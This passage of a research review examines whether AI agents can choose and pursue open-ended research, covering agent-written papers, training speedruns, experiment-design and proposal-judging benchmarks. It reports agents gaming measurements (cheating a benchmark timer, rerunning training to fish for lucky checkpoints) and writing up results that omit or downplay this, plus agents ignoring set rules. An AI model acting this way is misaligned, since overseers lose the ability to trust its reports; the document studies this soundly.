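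But the papers had problems that any reviewer could have seen. The agent's own AI reviewer, which had not seen the human paper, also called the traits hand-picked. Both papers ran past the conference's nine-page limit, which would have meant rejection without review. A bigger gap in the design is that nobody gave other researchers the same questions and six days, so it is unclear how many of them would have written an acceptable paper.

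### From 42 planned hours of exploration to five

In pilot runs, agents had committed to an approach too early. Kirgis and colleagues therefore told the agents not to start writing for 48 hours unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. This is how the personas run went:

1. The agent planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods. It quickly tested one, saw some basic positive results and ignored the other two. Its exploration ended after five hours.
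2. It had hoped to show that trained traits carry over to behavior it had not trained. An early test found no effect, so it dropped this claim, which was to have been the paper's main finding.
3. It put much more computing into the negative result, repeating it on Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and on a Llama model.
4. An AI reviewer gave its draft 3 out of 10. The agent ran the stronger experiments that the review asked for, and later compared its method with a rival one given the same training budget. The comparison overturned the draft's main claim.
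5. It declared the paper finished, although its own reviewer still rated it below acceptance. The researchers gave it another 24 hours.
6. It spent nine of those hours testing a new method, which clearly failed. It recorded the failure and stopped, having used just over a third of its model credit.

The agent rejected a hypothesis as hastily as it accepted a method. Kirgis and colleagues also noticed that the agents began with their most ambitious hypothesis, which is sensible only if the tests are good. Suppose the hypothesis is true, but the experiment is so small that it has only a 30% chance of detecting the effect. An agent that gives up after one failed test will abandon the true hypothesis 70% of the time. If it runs three independent tests and gives up only when all of them fail, it will abandon the hypothesis 34% of the time (0.7³). An agent that starts with its boldest idea and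 drops each idea after one weak test is likely to end up with one of its least ambitious.

Weak tests were only part of the problem. The tabular agent tried and rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, mostly on data it had artificially altered. Nguyen wrote that, in his experience, the signals it tried inside the model do not work, so better tests would probably have ruled them out too. The agent's bigger mistake was to then stop looking for another approach, with more than 100 hours left, and argue that no such detector could exist. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

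The agent fell back on an alarm that used only the model's predictions. It scored 0.76 on the artificial changes but 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Nguyen thought the alarm either repeated one earlier method or used part of another.

### Caveats instead of a new approach

Across 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it made many of the objections that Africa and Nguyen later raised. For the tabular paper, it pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics does not show that nothing better exists. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding qualifications. Africa observed that the personas agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

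Several features of the setup made this response more likely. The AI reviews listed fatal objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. Most of these reviews returned a "weak reject", which suggests a paper that needs a few repairs, while the human reviewers saw little worth saving. The most lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that too much weight. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed, so starting again risked leaving them with nothing to submit, while adding a caveat dealt with an objection immediately.

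Kirgis and his coauthors disagree about the cause. Some think the agents lack creativity, and others think they stick to their early conclusions. The agents could have started subagents with no memory of the failed work, but they rarely used subagents this way.

The bug in OpenClaw provided some evidence on this disagreement by forcing resets that made the agents lose accumulated context, 14 times in the tabular run and five times in the personas run. Cai and colleagues had found that clearing an agent's conversation history helped it escape a narrow set of ideas, but neither agent here returned with a fundamentally new approach. These resets were not controlled, and each one pointed the agent back to its project files, which described its current approach. Still, they suggest that clearing an agent's history may not be enough when its own notes lead it back to the same approach.

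More detailed instructions did not help much either. The agents acknowledged the rule about exploration time and later ignored it. Before the main runs, Kirgis and colleagues had another model, Claude Fable 5, redesign the setup using the pilot logs, and it made sweeping changes based on single examples. Turning on extended reasoning produced better papers than the pilots had, but with the same main failures. In Fujimura's development runs, by contrast, a few sentences were enough to move an agent to entirely different topics. Changing what an agent asks about may be much easier than making it persist with a hard question.

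The results also count against the idea that scores alone cause agents to favor refining. These agents had no score to raise but still retreated to smaller claims. However, they had to satisfy a reviewer, and a review can steer an agent much as a score does.

### A second model and twelve forecasts

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own agent software, to check whether OpenClaw had held the agents back. The new agent again ran experiments that were too small and, in the team's judgment, contributed nothing new, but it did find and use a real dataset in which the population had shifted.

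The Claude agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent, while GPT-5.6 Sol used all $3,000 in just over two days. It spent most of that trying different hypotheses and began testing one at scale only when most of the money was gone. This run is therefore a weaker example of premature commitment than the personas run, though the resulting paper had similar weaknesses.

Twelve of the coauthors made forecasts before seeing any results. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept, and individual estimates ranged from 10% or less to 95%. Seven expected any failure to come from poor creativity or judgment, and ten expected shortcuts that a skilled researcher would not take. Most predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors, which proved too pessimistic about the engineering. Most also expected agents to select favorable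 results, but the team found no significant attempt to make the findings look better than they were.

The forecasts help show how little can be learned from two papers. If each paper had a 30% chance of acceptance and the outcomes were independent, both would be rejected 49% of the time (0.7²). If the chance were 10%, both would be rejected 81% of the time. Two rejections are therefore only weak evidence for the lower estimate. The logs are more informative than the verdicts because they show the same kinds of mistakes in several runs.

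Reading logs involves judgment, however, and the team had a view beforehand. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for thinking AI is unlikely to improve itself without human researchers any time soon. They recruited coauthors who disagreed with them, released most of the logs and reviews, and said they would like people who disagree to join the core team for future evaluations.

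### Newer models on fifteen scientific problems

Kirgis and colleagues planned further shadow evaluations with newer models but had not published any by early December 2026. The closest later test is *Into the Unknown* by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), which covers 15 problems in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. For each problem, a scientist proposed a follow-up to one of their own papers and listed the conditions it had to meet. Some follow-ups were meant to produce a better method, but about half were exploratory, such as finding out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate.

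Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, with no time limit. None of the 135 papers met all of the scientist's conditions for success. That standard is harsh, since a paper could fail because of a missing log file, and 128 papers came with inadequate files or records. Progress is easier to see under a looser standard that required 90% of the conditions. GPT-6 Astra met it on four problems, Claude Opus 5.5 on three, and Claude Opus 4.8, the model in the personas and tabular runs, on none.

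The scientists set their conditions before seeing any machine-written paper, so they could not tailor them to the agents' mistakes. However, GPT-6 Astra graded the papers, including its own. Scientists checked a sample of papers written by other models, and GPT-6 Astra's grades matched all 41 of their judgments about whether a paper had achieved its goal. This check cannot rule out that GPT-6 Astra graded its own papers leniently.

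Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 attempts. In 34 of them, the agent recognized that it had not met a requirement, but instead of fixing the problem, it documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution. One agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had to find a better way to model the forces between atoms in metals. Its method beat the existing one when trained on part of the data but lost when trained on all of it, and it did worse on all three additional metals. After substantial attempts to improve the method, the agent acknowledged these failures and made them the focus of its paper.

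This resembles what the personas and tabular agents did, but it is harder to call a mistake. Nobody had done these follow-ups before, so some of the goals may be unachievable, and an honest report of failure might be the best available result. It is also unclear whether newer models do this less often. Lee and colleagues write that the 64 attempts covered all nine agents, but they drew the attempts from 105 papers that only seven of the agents produced.

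### When the agent chooses the question

People supplied the question in all of these experiments, so the results mostly concern an agent's ability to keep looking for an approach when the early evidence is discouraging. Posing a problem is a different skill, though the two can overlap, because a researcher whose attempts all fail may find a better way to state the problem. The tabular agent restated its problem, from building a detector to showing that none could exist. A sound argument for that would have given others something valuable to build on. But the agent had switched to a question that its failed experiments seemed to have answered already.

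By contrast, Fujimura's agent, which chose its own questions, produced a complete paper in all five of its evaluation runs. This is partly because the agent rated each candidate question for feasibility and had to narrow any that scored too low. The resulting choices were also repetitive. Four of the five studies used satellite data in the same recently released format, although no run had access to the others.

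Two outside AI models rated these questions on a five-point scale, giving averages of 3.2 and 3.4. No human experts rated them. In 19 of their 20 reviews, the models found that a study's design made its main answer partly predictable. Fujimura thinks the system is weakest at choosing a question that matters and whose answer the design does not settle in advance.

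## Tests of whether agents invent new training methods

An agent that chooses poor research questions might still answer someone else's question with a method so new that it gives other researchers new problems to study. Several tests in 2026 examined whether agents could invent such methods for training AI models, where a program can often measure quickly whether a method works.

Muon, an example from human research, is an optimizer, the part of a training program that adjusts a network's internal numbers. It came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight processors. Within the contest, Muon was a refinement because the goal stayed the same. Developers have since used it to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

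### Shallow and deep improvements

The AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) classified the speedrun's first 77 records, which cut the training time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026. It rated each record's depth, or how far the idea was from obvious:

- A shallow improvement adopts a library or changes a setting, such as upgrading to a newer version of the software.
- A moderate one takes expertise to adapt, such as a schedule that changes in three phases how many examples the model learns from at once.
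- A deep one is a novel idea or a surprising use of an idea from elsewhere, such as giving the model extra information about each pair of neighboring tokens (words or parts of words).
- A breakthrough is new research that others widely adopt, such as Muon.

METR separately recorded whether contestants had imported an idea unchanged, adapted it or invented it.

Shallow and moderate records produced most of the speedup. Together they made training about 21 times faster, while all 77 records made it 31 times faster, so the deep ideas and breakthroughs contributed a factor of only about 1.5. One shallow record, which switched to a newly released library, brought a 30% speedup. But contestants invented more as time went on. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, while a third of the later records were inventions.

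By then, AI agents had helped set four records, each with a human co-contributor. None of the records was deep or groundbreaking, but METR points out that four recent human records picked at random might look similar. One of the agents found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

In July, METR (2026) ran its own agents on the speedrun, spending up to $10,000 per run. In retests, Claude Opus 4.8's changes sped up training by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5's by about 1%, roughly what one or two human contributions achieve. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, most of which combined a few settings in different ways. The contest's maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs", but would have accepted about 70% of them and particularly liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of how the program loads data.

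Tuning may be a sensible choice on a limited budget. METR estimates that human contestants spent about eight times as much effort per 1% of speedup on inventions as on imported ideas. This figure is rough because a language model estimated the hours from the code, and its estimates only weakly matched what contestants reported. The figure also leaves out the work of whoever first came up with the imported idea.

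The agents may also have reached the limit of their ability. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that can reach only the lower branches will do well at first and then run out of fruit, so running it twice as long won't double the harvest.

### Designing experiments without writing code

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models and human experts on the same eight AI research problems. Each task specifies the research problem, so the benchmark covers only the part of research taste involved in designing and interpreting experiments.

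Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that models cannot learn the answers, but they published an unused task as a sample. It provides about 5 billion tokens of messy web text in nine languages, from which the researcher must choose 500 million to train a small model. The score depends on how well that model predicts good text in all nine languages.

When one agent both plans and codes, a bad result could come from the plan or the code. In TasteVal, the model under test only describes each experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results without giving advice. The 24 human experts, who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, directed the same coding model. People and models each had 40 hours on one processor. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline.

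Jaffe and Sherburn's main measure, the compute multiplier, compares how much processor time each side needs to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's hours / model's hours

If the expert takes all 40 hours to reach a final score that the model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model does worse than the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. If the expert passed that score after 10 hours, the model's multiplier would be 10/40 = 0.25.

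Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the multiplier measures only how soon a model reaches a given score. On a separate measure of final results, where the expert baseline is 1, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.14, and progress on that measure has not sped up.

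The experts were still better at judging whether a result was due to chance. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

### No inventions from models or experts

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model sort 540 submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, into four classes of novelty. The examples in this table are hypothetical answers to the sample task.

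| Class | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe, perhaps with different settings | Apply a standard quality filter and try several cutoffs |
| Composed | Combines published parts in a new way but leaves each part essentially unchanged | Join one paper's quality filter to another paper's rule for balancing languages |
| Modified | Changes the structure of at least one borrowed part | Rebuild a published filter so that a page's score depends on the pages already chosen |
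| Invented | Includes at least one structural part that does not exist in the literature | Choose pages with a new kind of filter that no earlier work had described |

None of the 540 submissions used a training method that the models had invented. The same check found none in about 1,600 experiments from the most successful tenth of runs, including experiments that failed, so the models were not proposing inventions and then discarding them.

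Newer models moved further from existing recipes. Each model before GPT-5.6 Sol had at most one modified submission out of 30, and modified submissions became more common starting with that model. Runs with a multiplier below 0.5 mostly produced tuned submissions, while higher-scoring runs mostly produced composed ones. This doesn't show that novelty raised the scores, since a more capable model may be better at getting a combination to work.

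Of the human experts' submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The experts invented nothing either.

Experts given the same score to raise and the same 40 hours also mostly recombined published parts, so the task probably explains at least part of why the models invented nothing. The models' result is therefore weaker evidence that people are more inventive. Tang and Yang's count of new research questions had no such human comparison.

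But the result does not show that people and models are equally inventive, because there were only 24 human runs. Even if one expert submission in 20 would normally be an invention, the chance of seeing none in 24 would be 29% (0.95²⁴). The speedrun shows that people do invent when many of them work on a problem for a long time. A contestant can wait months for a good idea, and contestants who never have one don't appear in the records.

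The two studies also define invention differently. METR counts as invented one speedrun idea that combined a technique from 2017 with ideas from a recent DeepSeek design. Under TasteVal's rules, that idea might count only as composed or modified. Claude Fable 5, the model that labeled the TasteVal submissions, could also search the web at length for precedents, and a search that thorough will find one for most ideas. So the speedrun's rate of one in three and TasteVal's rate of zero are not directly comparable.

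Agents may also fail to invent methods because they copy what they can look up. The AI company Prime Intellect suspected that its agents struggled to come up with new ideas because they focused too much on existing contributions. It ran another experiment without internet access, using models such as Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning ingredients resembled ones in the literature. However, the models could still draw on what they had learned in training, so the test removed only one source of imitation.

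### Matching a method the models had not seen

A more direct test is to pick a recent human invention and see whether an agent can find something as good. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports such a test, which the research group Epoch AI ran in October 2026. The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Roughly, a model gets feedback on a failed attempt, then trains to answer without the feedback as it would have answered with it.

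GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to develop a new technique for post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, and do everything from finding the idea to analyzing the results. Each received 3,000 hours of processor time and a strong existing method to beat. Neither had internet access or had seen the SDPO paper.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method, but made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and counted only the gains that the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

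Both agents overstated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up omitted them. Both write-ups also described the new mechanisms in detail, although these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. An agent's claim that its method is new is therefore poor evidence of novelty.

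Newer models had an advantage because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO, although it had searched the starting code for the name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments had negative results, much as the personas agent had dropped its main hypothesis. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original method's score.

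If agents fall short even when they know the answer, some of the shortfall must come from carrying the idea out, so a low score on this test does not measure inventiveness alone. The test also covered only one invention and had no human control group. Epoch AI could pick SDPO because it had already succeeded, while many other teams presumably looked for better training methods in the same period and found nothing comparable. Giving several human teams the same baseline and 3,000 hours would show how often people can invent a comparable method on demand.

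### An idea borrowed from another contest

Claude Fable 5 did better in a July 2026 test on the CIFAR-10 speedrun. The goal is to train a network as fast as possible, on one processor, to sort small images into ten categories with 94% accuracy. Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each had five runs, without internet access.

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat the record of 1.98 seconds. When they started from an older, slower solution, they improved it mostly by shortening the training schedule and adjusting settings, which METR would class as shallow changes. Fable 5 cut the record to 1.83 seconds (7.6%). It began training on images shrunk from 32 to 24 pixels across, moved up to 28, and finished at full size. Smaller images take less computing, which saved more time than the slightly longer schedule added.

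This technique, progressive resizing, was new to the CIFAR-10 contest, and Fable 5 used it in four of its five runs. But researchers had long used it in similar contests with larger images. METR would presumably call it imported, and in TasteVal's terms it is closer to composed than invented. Using it goes beyond changing settings, but it is not inventing a training method.

The weaker models had also thought of progressive resizing. Opus 4.8 listed it as a possible speedup in one run, but wrongly believed that a known solution already used it, and never tried it. GPT-5.5 also considered it without testing it. At least in this case, Fable 5's advantage was that it tried the idea and got it to work. Counting submissions by novelty would miss this, because agents don't submit ideas they never test.

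Fable 5 also found more ways to cheat the timer. Its best run was 22% faster than the record by the test's timer, but most of that gain came from tricks such as doing preparation before the timer started. It often turned to these tricks after it had finished what it considered its legitimate work and an automatic message told it to keep improving. As in the Arcadia Impact runs, the agent started gaming the measurement once it ran out of real improvements.

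The two results for Fable 5 are compatible. On CIFAR-10, a trial took about two seconds, and the agent could borrow a useful idea from a neighboring field. Improving post-training required longer experiments, and the method that Epoch AI hoped the agent would match was not in its training data. The tests differ in too many other ways to show which of these differences mattered most.

### Hiding the score

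All of these agents could check their progress against a score. To see how much that helped, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four TasteVal tasks that hid the model's scores and the method for calculating the final score. Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison with the experts was also unfair to the models, because the experts could see their scores.

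In almost every run, the models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and the resulting scores often predicted the real ones poorly. So a capable agent can create its own measure of success when someone has described the goal. But the models didn't have to decide what was worth measuring, because they were trying to guess a fixed score. The 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn sorted by novelty all came from the ordinary tasks, so they don't show whether hiding the score made the models' ideas more or less novel.

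METR has since asked models to design new AI evaluations for its researchers to judge. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers considered none of them useful. A good evaluation can give other researchers a problem to work on, as PGR did for weak-to-strong supervision, so designing one is closer to opening an agenda than speeding up a training run is. The standard was also high, because METR's staff design evaluations professionally.

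## Whether models can judge which research is worth doing

METR's researchers could turn down the evaluations that models had designed because they know what a useful evaluation looks like. A research agent working alone would have to make such judgments itself. Proposals take little effort to generate, but carrying one out can take a researcher weeks, as it did in Si and colleagues' study. An agent that generates a hundred new problems is not much use if it can't identify which ones deserve that time. An agent with bad judgment can also fail to pursue a good idea it already has, as when two models in the CIFAR-10 test generated the idea of progressive resizing but never tried it.

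### Choosing between two proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), an Anthropic benchmark, measures this kind of judgment by having a model read two proposals for AI safety research and predict which one an experienced researcher preferred. TASTE is easy to confuse with TasteVal, which tests how well models design experiments.

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had pitched to Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 read these and worked backward to questions that might have motivated them. One question was what research would help when defenses do well on prompt-injection benchmarks but fail against new attacks in real use. Baig and colleagues also wrote some questions themselves, and kept 45 in total. Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 proposals for each question. Automated filters, with some human feedback,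 cut each set of 80 to three.

One of the filters favored proposals that resembled the 93 written by humans. Baig and colleagues thought this improved quality but reduced novelty, so a proposal that posed an unfamiliar problem was less likely to reach the experts.

Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the 135 remaining proposals from 1 (a typical language model idea) to 5 (worthy of a full-time alignment researcher). Only 20 of their 1,071 overall scores were fives. Four researchers read the proposals for each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

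Baig and colleagues found that one researcher's initial preference matched those of the two researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Discussion alone didn't raise this rate. It rose to 68% only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after the discussion.

The benchmark therefore uses only pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence about both. Baig and colleagues also limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92. The correct answer for each pair is that one researcher's preference, not a consensus. The researchers in the other discussion pairs mostly agreed with it on 63 pairs and mostly disagreed on 16, with no majority on the rest. One person supplied 38 of the 92 answers, so a model's score depends heavily on how well it predicts that person's taste.

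### Close to guessing

Baig and colleagues estimated how well an expert would do by taking one score for each proposal, drawn at random from researchers who had not discussed that proposal with the researcher who supplied the answer. The proposal with the higher score was the preferred one 77% of the time. The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time.

| | All 92 pairs | Proposals for different questions (74 pairs) | Proposals for the same question (18 pairs) |
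|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (estimate) | 77% | 76% | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 69% | 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 66% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 52% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 49% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 47% | 22% |

For the models, the last two columns come from tests that showed them the question, while the first column averages results from tests with and without it.

Fable 5's lead could be luck. If all 19 models had been guessing independently, there would be about an even chance that at least one scored 60% or more. But Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time, which suggests it was doing more than guessing. The gap between models and experts is also uncertain. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, and without them the experts' estimate falls to about 70% while Fable 5 gets 62%.

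The models did worst when both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues had told researchers and models to judge the ideas themselves, not how well they answered the question. Even so, 42% of the models' explanations for these pairs rested mainly on how well the proposals answered the question, compared with 5% for pairs with different questions. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by 17 percentage points on average. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 18 pairs. The bias matters for opening agendas because a judge that rewards answering the question as asked will tend to mark down a proposal that changes the question.

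Baig and colleagues also had the five models rate which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was more important. The novelty ratings correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, but with the models' own preferences at only −0.22 to 0.12. The importance ratings correlated strongly with the models' preferences (0.56 to 0.83) and weakly with the researchers' (0.07 to 0.23). The models could therefore recognize a quality that correlated with the researchers' preferences, but they gave it almost no weight when choosing. If that holds up on a larger set of proposals, better instructions or training might fix part of the problem.

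Even a judge as good as the experts would struggle to find the rare good idea among many proposals. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposals are worth pursuing, and a judge sorts each one correctly 77% of the time. It will keep about 15 good proposals and 225 bad ones, so about one in 16 of those it keeps will be good. At 60% accuracy, the figure is one in 34, not much better than the one in 50 before sorting. Picking the better of two proposals is a different task from sorting them one by one, so these numbers are only a rough guide. But they suggest that generating more framings won't by itself produce a good agenda.

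### Proposals that divide the experts

After discussion, the researchers expressed 353 preferences between proposals for the same question, but only 19 met Baig and colleagues' requirements for confidence and score gap. Baig and colleagues had a good reason to filter the preferences, since there is little point in testing a model against answers that other experts would not give. When researchers had weak or medium confidence, their preferences matched other researchers' less than half the time.

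A proposal that could open an agenda seems especially likely to be among those removed. The Anthropic team had a language model sort 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by their main cause. More careful reading or clearer writing could fix about a third of them: one researcher had misread the proposal (17%) or didn't know about earlier work (9%), or both found the text confusing (6%). But in 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system would behave, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. In one discussion, a researcher favored a simple check of whether jailbreaks leave traces in a model, as a first step that other work could build on. Her partner thought it lacked novelty, and they still disagreed after discussing it.

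A new way of stating a problem invites these disagreements because few results exist yet to settle them. In 2019, two capable researchers could easily have both understood the paper on mesa-optimizers and still disagreed about whether trained networks would ever run their own searches, and so about whether the paper mattered. The paper would also have been a poor fit for TASTE, which covers only experimental projects that researchers rated as candidates for two people to work on for four months.

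Some contested proposals were still included, since a pair needed only one confident researcher. On the 16 pairs where most of the other researchers disagreed with the answer, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 each matched it nine times, but 16 pairs are too few to learn anything from. It also isn't clear that matching the answer would be a success, because Baig and colleagues compared models with experts' preferences rather than with how the projects turned out, and experts predicted outcomes poorly in Si and colleagues' study.

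A small trial also shows how much experts' choices can differ. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two machine-written proposals, which they had picked as the best of 40, in the real selection for the Fellows Program. They didn't reveal that a machine had written the proposals, and nobody noticed. The selectors ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last. The last-ranked proposal was to try many variations on a known way of making a model's written reasoning more faithful.

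### Better next steps in a research session

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Anthropic looked at sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a point where the researcher took an unproductive detour before the work got back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and had them suggest a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

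Across 129 such moments, the judge preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, 51% of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, the figure was 64%.

These numbers don't show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher's choice was known to have room for improvement. A reasonable alternative therefore had a good chance of looking better, and Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison was not like-for-like. It also ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of them.

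Suppose that Mythos Preview would also win 20% of the time at strong moments, and that every moment in a session is one kind or the other. If w is the share of moments when the researcher goes astray, the model's suggestion is better overall only if:

0.64w + 0.20(1 − w) > 0.5

This requires w to be above 0.68, so the researchers would have to be wrong more than two-thirds of the time. The calculation slightly understates the model's performance, because a suggestion just as good as the researcher's strong step presumably didn't count as better. Still, researchers at a leading AI company are unlikely to be wrong that often.

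The improvement between models is more informative, because both were tested on the same moments. Newer models seem to be getting better at spotting a more useful next step. But the tested models and the judge were all Claude models, so the judge may have shared some of the tested models' preferences.

It is also much easier to check a choice of next step than a choice of agenda. The researcher had already decided what to investigate, and by the end of the session the judge could see which directions had helped. It can take years to learn whether an agenda was worth pursuing, and nobody knew yet when the mesa-optimizer paper came out.

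Anthropic suggests that research taste may be "just another AI capability", one that models lack at first and later acquire. The next-step results support this for choices that can be judged by a session's outcome. TASTE shows no such trend. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, scored 51%, below the 56% scored by the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025. But a benchmark of 92 pairs could easily miss a modest improvement. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with experts. Anthropic lists "choosing which problems matter" among the things people still do better than models.

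### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

A finished piece of research depends on many judgments in a row, including which idea to use, whether a first attempt is good enough, and which result is the main one. Epoch AI tested models on this kind of work by giving them tasks its own staff do. An October 2026 round had 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) defines a model's score as the share of an employee's requirements that its work meets. At 100%, Epoch AI would be willing to hand the task over to the model.

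The top-scoring models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that could be run. The models also misjudged results. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

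Epoch AI tested six newer models in November. According to Hong's 2026 article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, all six fell short of the employee standard on every task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

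A model that reuses ideas can still suggest promising directions, since a familiar direction may be promising. Relying on a first attempt is more clearly a failure of judgment, much like the personas agent's early commitment to a single method. But Epoch AI used its own tasks and standards, and much of its work is collecting and analyzing data about AI, so the results may not carry over to alignment research.

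Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. This bias is a particular problem for agents that choose among their own proposals, as the first AI Scientist did. If a person offered such an agent a better way to state its problem, the agent might well keep its own version. A judge model from another company might not share that bias, but it would still need good judgment, and on TASTE no company's models were clearly better than chance.

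## Open problems in mathematics solved by AI

Poor judgment about which problems deserve attention matters less when other people have already chosen the problems. Over centuries, mathematicians have built up a stock of problems they agree are worth solving, and in 2026 AI systems began to solve some of the most famous ones. On November 20, Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function that controls how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. The proof was a major result, but it refined an existing agenda, because Bernhard Riemann had posed the problem in 1859.

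### Counting the solved problems

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong in December, measures the recent surge in solved problems, which includes this proof. It ranks open problems by how often research papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. Mathematicians had been solving fewer than one of these problems a year on average, so the pace rose more than sixtyfold.

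Mentions measure fame as well as importance, and AI companies have a reason to try famous problems first. The share of problems solved is much lower in a broader sample. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined 372 results that OpenAI published in October, from about 4,000 open problems it had given to an internal model. Of these results, 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases, so the model fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those attempted. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing, and almost all came from one agent with one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

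There are other ways to decide which problems count. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) has language models judge which of two problems is more important. The October results covered 90 of its 500 problems. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) uses earlier lists by mathematicians, such as David Hilbert's, and calls the resulting measure crude. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* relies on mathematicians to grade the significance of the open problems in its own collection.

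These counts are strong evidence about solving problems but no evidence about posing them, because they all begin with problems that somebody has already posed. If an AI system had posed an excellent conjecture in November, it would not have been on any older list, and papers would hardly have mentioned it by December.

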